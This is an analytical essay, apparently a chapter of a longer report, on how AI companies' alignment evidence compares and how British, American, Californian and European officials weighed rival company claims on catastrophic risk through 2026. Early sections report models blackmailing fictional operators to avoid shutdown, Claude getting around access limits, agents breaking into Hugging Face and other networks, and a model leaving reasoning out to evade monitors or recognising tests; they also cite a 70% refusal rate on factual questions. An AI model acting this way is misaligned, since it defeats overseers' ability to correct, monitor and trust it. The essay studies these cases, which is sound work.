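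Anthropic has continued to look for smaller failures. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude got around access limits or submitted a sensitive form on a real website, some of them involving American government sites. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the break-ins, with minimal real-world effects.

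### When outsiders and rivals do the marking

Companies evaluate their own models in system cards, so tests by a rival are valuable. In the best example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025. Each relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could see how the models behaved.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to preserve themselves or undermine oversight. It reported that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned as its own models. The general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Anthropic expected to help with simulated misuse. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their fictional operators to avoid being shut down when the scenario gave them a strong incentive and a clear opportunity.

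OpenAI found that Claude models were good at respecting the order of priority between a developer's instructions and a user's, but declined to answer as many as 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models declined far less often and made more things up.

Neither company found its rival's models unusually dangerous, although each would have gained from saying so. Anthropic praised o3 even though it competed directly with Claude. The exercise showed that the two companies had similar ideas about what to test and could largely agree on the results. But the models are now several generations old, Meta did not take part, and both companies relied on artificial scenarios that later models would be more likely to recognise as tests.

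The Future of Life Institute has published an AI Safety Index since 2024, most recently in summer 2026. The institute is an advocacy group that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Its staff gather evidence from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, information sharing and plans for preventing existential harm. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall and Meta got a D. No company scored above a D for existential safety.

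The institute chooses the questions and the experts, and it has a stake in the conclusion that companies are not safe enough. That doesn't make the grades wrong, and the institute publishes the evidence that the panel uses. The grades also reward disclosure, so a company that publishes little will score badly even if its models behave as well as anyone's. Meta's D is therefore better evidence about its openness and planning than about how well it aligns its models. The low marks for existential safety concern plans for systems that do not exist yet, and no test result from a current model would raise them much.

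### Texts that rival staff signed together

Researchers from competing companies have put their names to the same documents several times, and those documents suggest that the companies disagree less about the technical evidence than they do in public.

In July 2025 about 40 researchers published a paper on chain-of-thought monitoring. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one from Meta, Joshua Saxe. They argued that a model's written reasoning offered a rare chance to see what it intended, but that this chance could be lost if further training made the reasoning less readable or new designs let models think without using words. They recommended that developers measure how easy each model is to monitor and consider the result when deciding how to train and release it.

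OpenAI's results for Astra, 14 months later, bear out the warning. But companies can agree on a danger and still disagree about what to do. OpenAI measured a decline in monitorability, published it and called preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, but still released the model, with more monitoring.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 employees' letter that a Meta vice president signed, is weaker evidence about alignment because it asks for a policy. Someone could support having the option of a slowdown without believing that current alignment methods will fail.

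In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including staff of rival companies, published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress far outpaces people's ability to follow it. According to Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that take months. If so, developers would have less than two years to find out whether today's alignment methods work on such systems.

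At least two of the three texts had signatories from Meta. None of the texts commits a company to anything, and people who sign such documents are probably more worried than the average employee. But the signatures show that a researcher can work for Meta without sharing Zuckerberg's view of the problem.

### Will present methods hold?

Companies on both sides of the public argument have reported a good deal of hopeful evidence. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts after its break-ins and found no other case as severe as the four it had disclosed. In those four, it found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to escape oversight. Its recent models have become less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence, and adding more alignment exercises to their training seems to help. Its newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably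 caught the behaviour seen in the break-ins.

An Anthropic study from August 2026 is more ambitious. Automated researchers, AI systems that do research, mitigated ten target failures in other models. OpenAI's Superalignment team had hoped for something like this in 2023. If the approach keeps improving, alignment work could speed up along with the capabilities that make it necessary. But these researchers were working on known failures. The third claim in the list from Anthropic's Risk Report concerns a misalignment that nobody has noticed, which an automated researcher can't fix until a person or system finds it.

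The companies' reports support several of the same conclusions. Current training makes known kinds of misbehaviour rarer but does not eliminate them. Tests before release miss important failures. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are useful, but a model can defeat them by leaving out the important part, as Astra did when instructed to, or by giving a misleading account of its situation. Anthropic found that its reasoning monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

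Meta has published less evidence on these points, but its safety framework is consistent with them. Meta watches two controls. Anthropic's figures on evaluation awareness suggest that testing before release is weakening, and OpenAI's results for Astra suggest the same about monitoring in operation, so by Meta's own definition these findings should worry it.

The dispute is over which trend in the same reports to extrapolate. An optimist can point out that misbehaviour has fallen from one model to the next, often by half or more, and expect engineers to keep reducing it. A pessimist can point out that the same models have become better at recognising tests and at keeping things out of their reasoning, which makes each fall in measured misbehaviour slightly weaker evidence of improvement. Much of the optimist's evidence comes from tests whose reliability the pessimist doubts, so more results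 of the same kind would not change either one's mind.

Researchers could make progress by measuring how much a model's behaviour changes when it believes it is being tested, a result cheema asked Anthropic to publish. They could also compare predictions from pre-release tests with what monitors find once people are using the model. A match across several generations of increasingly capable models would be a strong reason to trust the falling numbers. Anthropic had one such comparison in 2026, between its checks on Mythos 5 and the break-ins, and the checks failed.

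Even a good record would not settle the matter for systems much more capable than the people supervising them, because those systems could fail in ways no earlier model could. This is why Anthropic warns that dangerous tendencies might change suddenly. People inside the companies draw different conclusions from much the same data. Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger differ in emphasis at Anthropic, as do Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang at Meta. OpenAI counts Astra as a step forward in alignment, while Korbak, one of its researchers, is deeply worried about where the trend in monitoring leads.

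## How have officials weighed rival company claims in inquiries and rule-making?

Officials have rarely decided which company is right about catastrophic risk. In four well-documented cases, from London, Washington, California and Brussels, they broke the dispute into smaller questions, answered the ones they could, and put off the rest. Where they made rules, they mostly required companies to disclose more.

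### The House of Lords inquiry

In July 2023, the Communications and Digital Committee of Britain's House of Lords opened the inquiry that led to its report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Members heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, advised them.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned companies with opposed interests in the same session. Its *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records testimony from Owen Larter of Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer at the time, and Rob Sherman of Meta. Larter wanted the government to license the most capable future models and the data centres that train them. He also doubted that developers should release such models openly. Sherman replied that licensing would limit competition because only large companies could cope with approval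 in advance. He preferred assessments that developers carry out and document themselves.

Baroness Harding asked whether there could be something in between, like company accounts, which the government doesn't approve but which must meet a clear standard. "Yes, that is exactly right," Sherman said. Companies would have to meet agreed standards and record how they had done so, and a regulator could check their work afterwards. The exchange showed that Meta, which objected to licences, would accept compulsory standards with later inspection. California and the European Union both eventually took a similar position.

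The chair, Baroness Stowell, learned less when she asked whether anyone could recall an unsafe model after release. Sherman described checks before release, a guide for businesses that build on the model, and filters on its answers. None of these measures can retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. Google DeepMind had told the committee that users can get round any safeguard on an openly available model and that the spread of its capabilities is irreversible. That argument suits a company that sells closed models, but the point about irreversible spread holds for any file that people can copy.

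The Lords committee recognised that commercial interests had partly shaped the arguments and declined to favour open or closed models. It thought a ban on open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective, but it found that highly capable ones posed a credible security risk. It asked the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to review how far developers could safely publish the code, weights and training data of some kinds of model. It also wanted the government to make market competition an explicit policy objective. Computing's *'Open source must be part of AI future', Lords committee* reports Stowell's view that the government must not take sides.

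The committee thought regulatory capture could happen even if no official acted improperly. Officials who lack technical knowledge may rely on a small group of industry experts and absorb their assumptions. The committee recommended measuring how new policies affect competition, having people systematically look for flaws in draft policies, training officials, and publishing proposed standards for consultation. It also questioned Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, who had invested heavily in AI companies. Members found no sign that his investments had influenced policy, but they wanted the government to disclose more about how it managed such conflicts of interest.

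The committee was less careful about probabilities. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage, and judged one unlikely within three years. It called concern about threats to humanity as a whole exaggerated, and said they would almost certainly not materialise within three years and very probably not within ten. Yet the evidence supported uncertainty better than near-certainty. The committee had itself found that there were no agreed warning signs for a rapid escalation of capabilities, and its witnesses disagreed. Phil Blunsom of the AI company Cohere saw no strong existential risk from language models, while Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, could not say with any certainty that solving the missing pieces would take more than 20 years.

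The government accepted much of the committee's general argument but fewer of its specific proposals. Donelan (2024), the technology secretary, replied that staff joining the institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, and that future rules would try to spare valuable open-source work. The committee had called it naive to rely on voluntary commitments and asked for mandatory tests of high-risk models. Donelan agreed that the most powerful systems might need binding rules, but would not rush to legislate before the government understood the evidence.

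According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Stowell replied in May 2024, again asking for competition to be an explicit objective in the way officials design and review policy. She was harsher about copyright, where ministers had avoided choosing between technology companies and publishers. The House of Lords' *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report* quotes her view that holding back amounted to a "de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices". Her point also applies to catastrophic risk, because when officials put off a decision, whoever benefits from the existing rules keeps that advantage in the meantime.

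The voluntary arrangement was still in place in the autumn of 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), and pointed out that the AI Security Institute has no statutory powers. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed what was missing, including legal powers to access models, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop a developer. The Lords had wanted mandatory tests nearly three years earlier.

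### The NTIA report on open weights

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to advise on powerful models with widely available weights. The work went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. It published a list of questions in February 2024 and received 332 comments.

Meta argued that openness makes models safer, as Zuckerberg later did in his July 2024 letter. OpenAI thought there was a place for both open and closed release, but said a closed service had let it take steps such as closing the accounts of hackers linked to foreign governments. It added that nobody had enough evidence to rule catastrophic risks in or out.

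NTIA compared the comments with published research rather than running the models itself. It assessed the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the danger they add to what already exists. Commenters who warned about biological weapons, for example, had to show that an attacker could do more with an open model than with a closed model or an internet search. Studies by RAND and OpenAI in early 2024 had found little or no such gain from the models available then.

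NTIA concluded in its July 2024 report that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but also did not rule out a future need for restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. Meta got the outcome it wanted for the time being, but this process could later lead to the restrictions favored by people worried about open weights.

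President Trump revoked Biden's order six months later, and his administration has since promoted open models. The facts NTIA relied on also changed quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's February 2025 statement that its "deep research" system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Open models then reached the frontier in the summer of 2026. By NTIA's reasoning, these two developments should have led to a new assessment. The government's testing centre has examined several Chinese open models, but no federal body appears to have repeated the full comparison.

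### California's long argument

In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent disasters, be able to shut down models they controlled, and pay for outside audits.

Meta's letter on the bill came from Rob Sherman, who had told the Lords seven months earlier that clear standards and later inspection would be acceptable. In the letter, he objected that the bill relied on standards that did not exist and would endanger the open models that small businesses use. The two statements are compatible, because he had told the Lords that everyone must first agree on the standards, but a company that takes this position can oppose every bill until somebody writes them.

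OpenAI also opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California and that Congress should make the rules. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, so leaving would not exempt a company from it. He could make this argument without judging whether OpenAI was sincere.

Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. It objected to creating a state agency for frontier models and to letting the state enforce safety practices before any harm occurred. Lawmakers removed the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred, among other changes. In August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. His qualified support was more informative than a slogan, but it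 came after Anthropic had weakened the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked three academics to help the state find a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

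Their working group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and issued its final report in June. It looked at how governments had handled industries that knew more than their regulators, including tobacco, whose makers had hidden what they knew about its harms. It recommended public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents, and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It also said that evidence of risks from biological weapons and loss of control had grown since the draft, citing developers' own test reports.

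Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. An earlier version also required outside audits, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

SB 53 applies to models above roughly the same computing threshold as SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed on the stated grounds that it left out small models. SB 53 leaves them out even more firmly, because its strictest duties fall only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The bills differ mainly in how much they demand, which suggests that his stated reason was not the main obstacle.

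Events in the summer of 2026 made a gap in the law more obvious. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's network during a cybersecurity test without injuring anyone might not meet either description. The companies may therefore not have had to report the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, which were the most important evidence about loss of control that year.

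OpenAI endorsed four more California bills on 9 September 2026, too late to influence the two that Newsom signed that day. The endorsement followed the Hugging Face break-in, which may have swayed the company more than two years of hearings had.

### The European code of practice

The European Union had already passed its AI Act when it asked how developers should comply. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but leaves the details to a voluntary code. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting groups, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. The chairs published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025.

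Developers also met the chairs in separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave developers more influence than civil society groups had. The chairs needed the companies' technical knowledge to write workable rules, a dependence the Lords had warned about. But the drafts were public, so anyone could compare one with the next, which was the protection the Lords had recommended.

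The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. METR quotes its rule that developers must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This prevents a company from using a scale whose top level its newest model has already reached, so that no further increase in risk would trigger action.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Because the code also covers copyright, Meta's refusal is weak evidence of how it rates catastrophic risk. Companies could accept the safety commitments separately, as xAI did by signing only the chapter on safety and security.

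| Measure | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step once signed | Endorsed it three weeks before signature | Asked the state to treat companies that had signed the EU code as compliant |
| EU code (2025) | Refused to sign | Signed | Signed |

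OpenAI's request to California makes its European signature look like less of a concession, because a company that has already accepted one set of rules gains if it can use them to avoid a second. Anthropic eventually supported every measure in the table, though its support for SB 1047 depended on amendments. Meta did not support any of them before it became law.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, whose revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $6 billion. Because Meta refused to sign the code, it has to prove compliance with the Act in some other way and can expect more questions.

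No fine against a frontier developer appears to have been announced by early December, but four months is a short time for a regulator that must first gather evidence and hear the company's defence. The prospect of enforcement may have influenced companies earlier. The code lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must always assess, and Meta added it to its own framework four months before enforcement began. Meta's models were also becoming more capable, which may be enough to explain the change.

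### How firms answered the same question in 2025

Hearings and letters show what a few companies thought about a particular proposal. In early 2025 the White House asked everyone the same open question about its AI plan, which makes it easier to see how positions varied across the industry. Carvão and colleagues defined six outlooks, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk", and used a language model to assign up to two to each comment.

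The researchers first compared two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models' labels matched about 99% of the time for the type of organisation and about 85% of the time for its outlook. They then used Gemini for the full set because it was cheaper. They removed 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague and corrected some mistakes by hand. That left 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else.

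Large companies split roughly by what they sell. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon wanted speed and fewer rules. Microsoft and IBM, which sell to cautious corporate customers, stressed trust but preferred voluntary standards. Anthropic wanted the government to keep its AI testing institute and to require tests where evidence showed a critical national security risk. Intel was also labeled a "safety advocate", but mostly because it promoted security features built into the hardware it sells.

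The three companies split differently over open weights than over speed. Meta said that export controls on open models would only weaken American interests. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on certain model weights, and OpenAI called the choice between open and closed a false one. A single scale from "cautious" to "reckless" would not show this difference, because Meta and OpenAI agreed about speed but disagreed about openness.

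Microsoft's submission also shows that a company can adapt to its audience. It asked the Lords for a licensing system in 2023, shortly after Britain had hosted a summit on AI safety. Less than two years later, it emphasised voluntary frameworks to an administration that had ordered the removal of barriers to AI development. Its view of the risks may also have changed, but officials should consider who each submission was written for.

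The labels are rough. The researchers instructed the model to classify comments about American leadership in international competition under national security. The White House had asked for a plan to promote American leadership, so many respondents had reason to mention it regardless of their views on defence. Two models agreed on 85% of the labels, but both could be wrong when they agreed. Carvão is a former IBM executive, and the paper has not been through formal review. The findings about individual companies are more reliable, because the researchers read and quoted those submissions themselves.

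Officials can't simply count the comments either, because more than 97% of those kept came from a "civil society" group that included JPMorgan Chase and the US Chamber of Commerce as well as private citizens and universities. They also can't cross-examine a written comment, and nobody asked Meta the follow-up question that Harding asked Sherman.

### What the methods can settle

Some officials have split the question of AI risk into parts. The Lords separated everyday misuse from catastrophe, and NTIA separated the danger of AI from the danger added by open weights. Splitting helps when the parts need different evidence or when a company has a stake in only some of them. It also let NTIA reach a firm answer about the models of 2024 without forecasting those of 2030. But judging each part separately may miss risk that accumulates. If each new open model made an attack 10% more likely to succeed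 than the previous one did, no single release would look alarming compared with what was already available, but after ten releases the attack would be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

Disclosure rules can establish what a company promised and, with inspectors or whistleblowers, whether it kept the promise. SB 53 largely lets each company decide what to promise, so it could punish a careful company whose precise framework is easier to violate than a vague one. The European code limits this problem by requiring measurable risk levels. Neither rule can show whether a published threshold is the right one. Definitions of "catastrophic" also vary, with SB 53 setting the line at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the Lords setting it at 1,000 deaths.

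Officials have appointed independent experts, who can explain which claims have good evidence behind them and have less to gain from the answer than the companies do. These experts still bring opinions. Before joining California's working group, Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her start-up had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of the bill. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the European drafting groups on safety, had supported the bill and often warns about human extinction. Li's group later recommended outside evaluation and incident reporting, and its advice is more persuasive because not all of its members had wanted SB 1047. But independent experts also rely on the companies for data. California's group, for example, updated its view of the danger using reports that developers had chosen to publish.

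Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can test whether a particular model can now do a particular dangerous thing, which testimony cannot establish. They need no permission to test open-weight models, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but they generally depend on developers for early access to closed ones. Models that recognise when they are being tested are as much a problem for the institutes as for the companies. When the Lords took evidence, the British government's chief scientific adviser said that AI had no tests comparable even to the first stage of a drug trial. The institutes have learned a great deal since, but a single test result still cannot show how hard alignment is.

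Officials can choose a rule that everyone can accept. This settles what a government can do now, which is often what officials most need. Sherman's answer to Harding and SB 53 both point to the same compromise, in which companies write down their safeguards and somebody checks them. The compromise doesn't settle who is right, and the provisions dropped to reach it tend to be the ones that would have burdened the companies most. In California those included outside audits and the duty to be able to shut a model down. At the extreme, everyone can accept a rule because it binds nobody, as with the White House Accord. The European Union avoided giving the most reluctant company a veto by passing the law first and negotiating the details afterwards, so Meta was still bound by the Act when it turned down the code.

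## How did Washington choose between the companies in 2025 and 2026?

The Trump administration chose between the companies through export controls, procurement decisions, phone calls and a lunch, and never held an inquiry into which of them was right about catastrophic risk. It was not neutral, because the armed forces and law enforcement wanted to use the companies' models, and the president saw AI as a contest with China and a driver of stock market gains. Officials disagreed with one another, and policy changed direction several times within a year.

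### The quarrel with Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The administration already held that suspicion. Vice President JD Vance had told a Paris summit that February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that he also suggested companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

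Sacks was replying to Jack Clark's essay about fear, but Anthropic's support for a California law, SB 53, seems to have mattered more. eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025) cites Bloomberg's view that this support was a key catalyst. The White House had backed a failed attempt to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which Anthropic called "too blunt". SB 53 would be a poor way to shut out start-ups, since its strictest duties don't apply to small companies. Clark called the criticism "perplexing" and asked whether Sacks had published his own approach to federal regulation. The question was fair, because the White House did not publish its framework for legislation until the following March.

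Unnamed senior White House officials also complained to Semafor that Anthropic would not let anyone use its models for domestic surveillance and had turned down requests from contractors working with the FBI and the Secret Service. In some cases Claude was the only leading system cleared for top-secret work, so the contractors had no good substitute.

The same disagreement led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not lift its limits. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, with mixed results that spring. The label normally applies to suppliers that might let a foreign adversary into American systems. Here the Pentagon used it to punish Anthropic for its contract terms, so the label isn't evidence that the Pentagon thought Anthropic was wrong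 about AI risk.

### One model alarms the White House

Officials became much more worried in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Mint's *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal story, describes Vance as alarmed on a call with the heads of the largest AI companies. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argued that the model had made officials reconsider AI safety after a year of all but sneering at it.

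In May the White House prepared an executive order inviting companies to give federal agencies up to 90 days' access to their most powerful models before release. Hours before the signing ceremony, with some executives already on their way to Washington, Trump called it off. He said he disliked the draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Accounts of what changed Trump's mind conflict. According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, a senior White House official told Politico that Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI adviser, phoned Trump that morning without warning staff. Sacks had earlier signalled that he could accept the draft, but now worried that a voluntary review would become mandatory in practice. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*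 reports that Musk said this was false and that Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the cancellation. The evidence for Sacks's call is therefore stronger than for the other two, though it also comes from an unnamed official.

The calls delayed and weakened the policy but did not stop it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had broadly supported the draft, while other companies had pushed to cut the 90 days to 14. The order Trump issued in early June allows a voluntary review of up to 30 days, according to Fortune (2026).

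That same month the government went much further with Anthropic. It imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the company's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that both companies called the moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

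Anthropic's objection was awkward because Amodei had asked that month for government power to block dangerous models. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, pointed out a similar tension in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, noting that Anthropic had protested against a White House move while asking in an advertisement who would hit the brakes if necessary. Amodei could answer that he wanted a law with published tests and that officials had acted without either, but a company that asks for government oversight should expect some decisions to go against it.

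The administration was no more consistent. In October its AI adviser had accused Anthropic of inventing dangers, and by June the administration considered Anthropic's product too dangerous for foreigners to use. Different officials were behind the two positions, and a model that can break into computers is a different worry from one that escapes human control. But *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives who had supported Trump because he promised deregulation told Politico his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, also said that summer that companies needed clear rules instead of "constantly changing dictates from the White House".

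### A supervisor modelled on Wall Street's

Demis Hassabis published his plan for a standards body in mid-July. A board including independent technical experts and representatives of open-model developers would run the body, and the industry would pay for most of it. Companies would submit their most advanced models before selling them. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) reports that Hassabis also thought the body could start a coordinated slowdown if one became necessary. Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Musk all praised the plan.

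People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design the administration's own version, an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Bessent hoped to reassure both banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies tired of unpredictable orders. By August the White House had circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but drafting then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which cites two people who had seen a draft.

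FINRA can discipline its members because federal law backs it. Brokers who deal with the public have to join, and the SEC must approve FINRA's rules, which protects it from antitrust suits. A similar body for AI would also need a law, Le360 reports, even if the companies set it up themselves. A president could have announced one by executive order, but without Congress it would probably have lacked compulsory membership and antitrust protection. Meta could have stayed out, as it did with the European code.

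OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported. The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 September that Jensen Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk had by then separately told Trump of their concerns, after which he did not pursue the idea. According to 정 (2026), *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*, they feared that the body would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, objected to how it would be set up and run, and preferred to keep existing regulation. Musk had changed sides since July, and the accounts do not explain why.

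Many outlets, including Forbes, carried the story, but they mostly repeated the Journal and add little independent confirmation. The Journal's account also shows only that the conversations came before Trump's inaction. Trump was already hostile to new regulation, and his advisers were divided. Wiles and Bessent wanted more oversight, while Sacks wanted as little as possible. However, administration officials told AI executives that it was hard to build consensus on a framework because chief executives who opposed it kept contacting Trump directly, which suggests that the calls mattered. This detail comes from *Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang convinced Trump to block AI regulatory agency*, a post on the gossip site Celebitchy that quotes a summary of the Journal's report.

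The argument about concentrated power has some merit, because the three companies would have supplied most of the money and expertise, and any test is easier for the company whose methods shaped it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez competes with them, but so do Zuckerberg and Musk, and Huang sells chips to all sides.

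These objections are mainly about who would govern the body, and its designers could have changed that. FINRA's own board has more members from outside the industry than from within it, and reserves seats for small firms. Townhall's *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) made the more fundamental objection that open-source development cannot survive once government requires a central gatekeeper. That is true if developers have a duty to recall models, but they can submit a model for testing and still publish its weights afterwards. The three chief executives apparently asked Trump to drop the idea rather than redesign it.

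### What officials said about the warnings

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, which forced officials to respond in public. Trump told reporters in Ireland the next day that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it there. He blamed the warnings on negative forces stirring up fear of things that would never happen, according to 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026). He also called the warnings hoaxes, and Axios reported that he considered a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needed. He gave no technical reason. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so at least one of the feared events had already happened.

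Vance took the danger more seriously. On 14 September he said AI obviously carried risks, but he felt "a little bit weird" about frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* quotes him as saying it felt "a little bit ... like a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not name a company or say what he thought they stood to gain. He wanted Congress and the White House to agree on any rules so that they would last, and the United States to stay ahead of China.

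Vance was sharper in an interview with the *All-In* podcast, which Townhall quoted two days later. He said that people who thought they were building Frankenstein should stop, and that they should give other companies the tools to defend themselves instead of asking for regulation. He complained that Anthropic's newest models could hack, but businesses desperate for defences could not get access to them. Giving companies these tools is a reasonable answer to misuse, but would help much less against loss of control. Anthropic says it dropped its pledge to pause because less careful rivals would carry on, and the same problem applies to telling one company to stop.

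Vance was right to ask what the companies stood to gain, but he doesn't appear to have asked the same about Huang and Zuckerberg, whose businesses benefit from light regulation. On the day of Vance's "Trojan horse" remark, Huang called the warnings "irresponsible" at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump phoned Huang while he was on stage, and Huang thanked him for "seeing through" the warnings.

### How Zuckerberg's draft became the accord

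The White House Accord began at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, in the last full week of September. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and the two discussed concerns about AI regulation. Gold (2026) first reported this in the Semafor article *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, citing one source familiar with the matter.

Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles that the big companies could accept before their next meeting with Trump. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which summarizes Semafor's account, reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft and Huang helped gather support. Two more sources confirmed the story to Semafor. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico then confirmed it with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect.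 Two of them said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

These sources are all anonymous, but the account is stronger than the one about the calls in May, because two newsrooms confirmed it and nobody appears to have denied it. It is also consistent with what Johnson said outside the White House on 29 September, that he had been urging Trump for weeks to hold the meeting.

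The executives agreed over lunch that day to sign. According to the Journal, Huang and others questioned Amodei about his warnings only afterward, so the confrontation did not decide whether Anthropic would sign. They then stood together before reporters.

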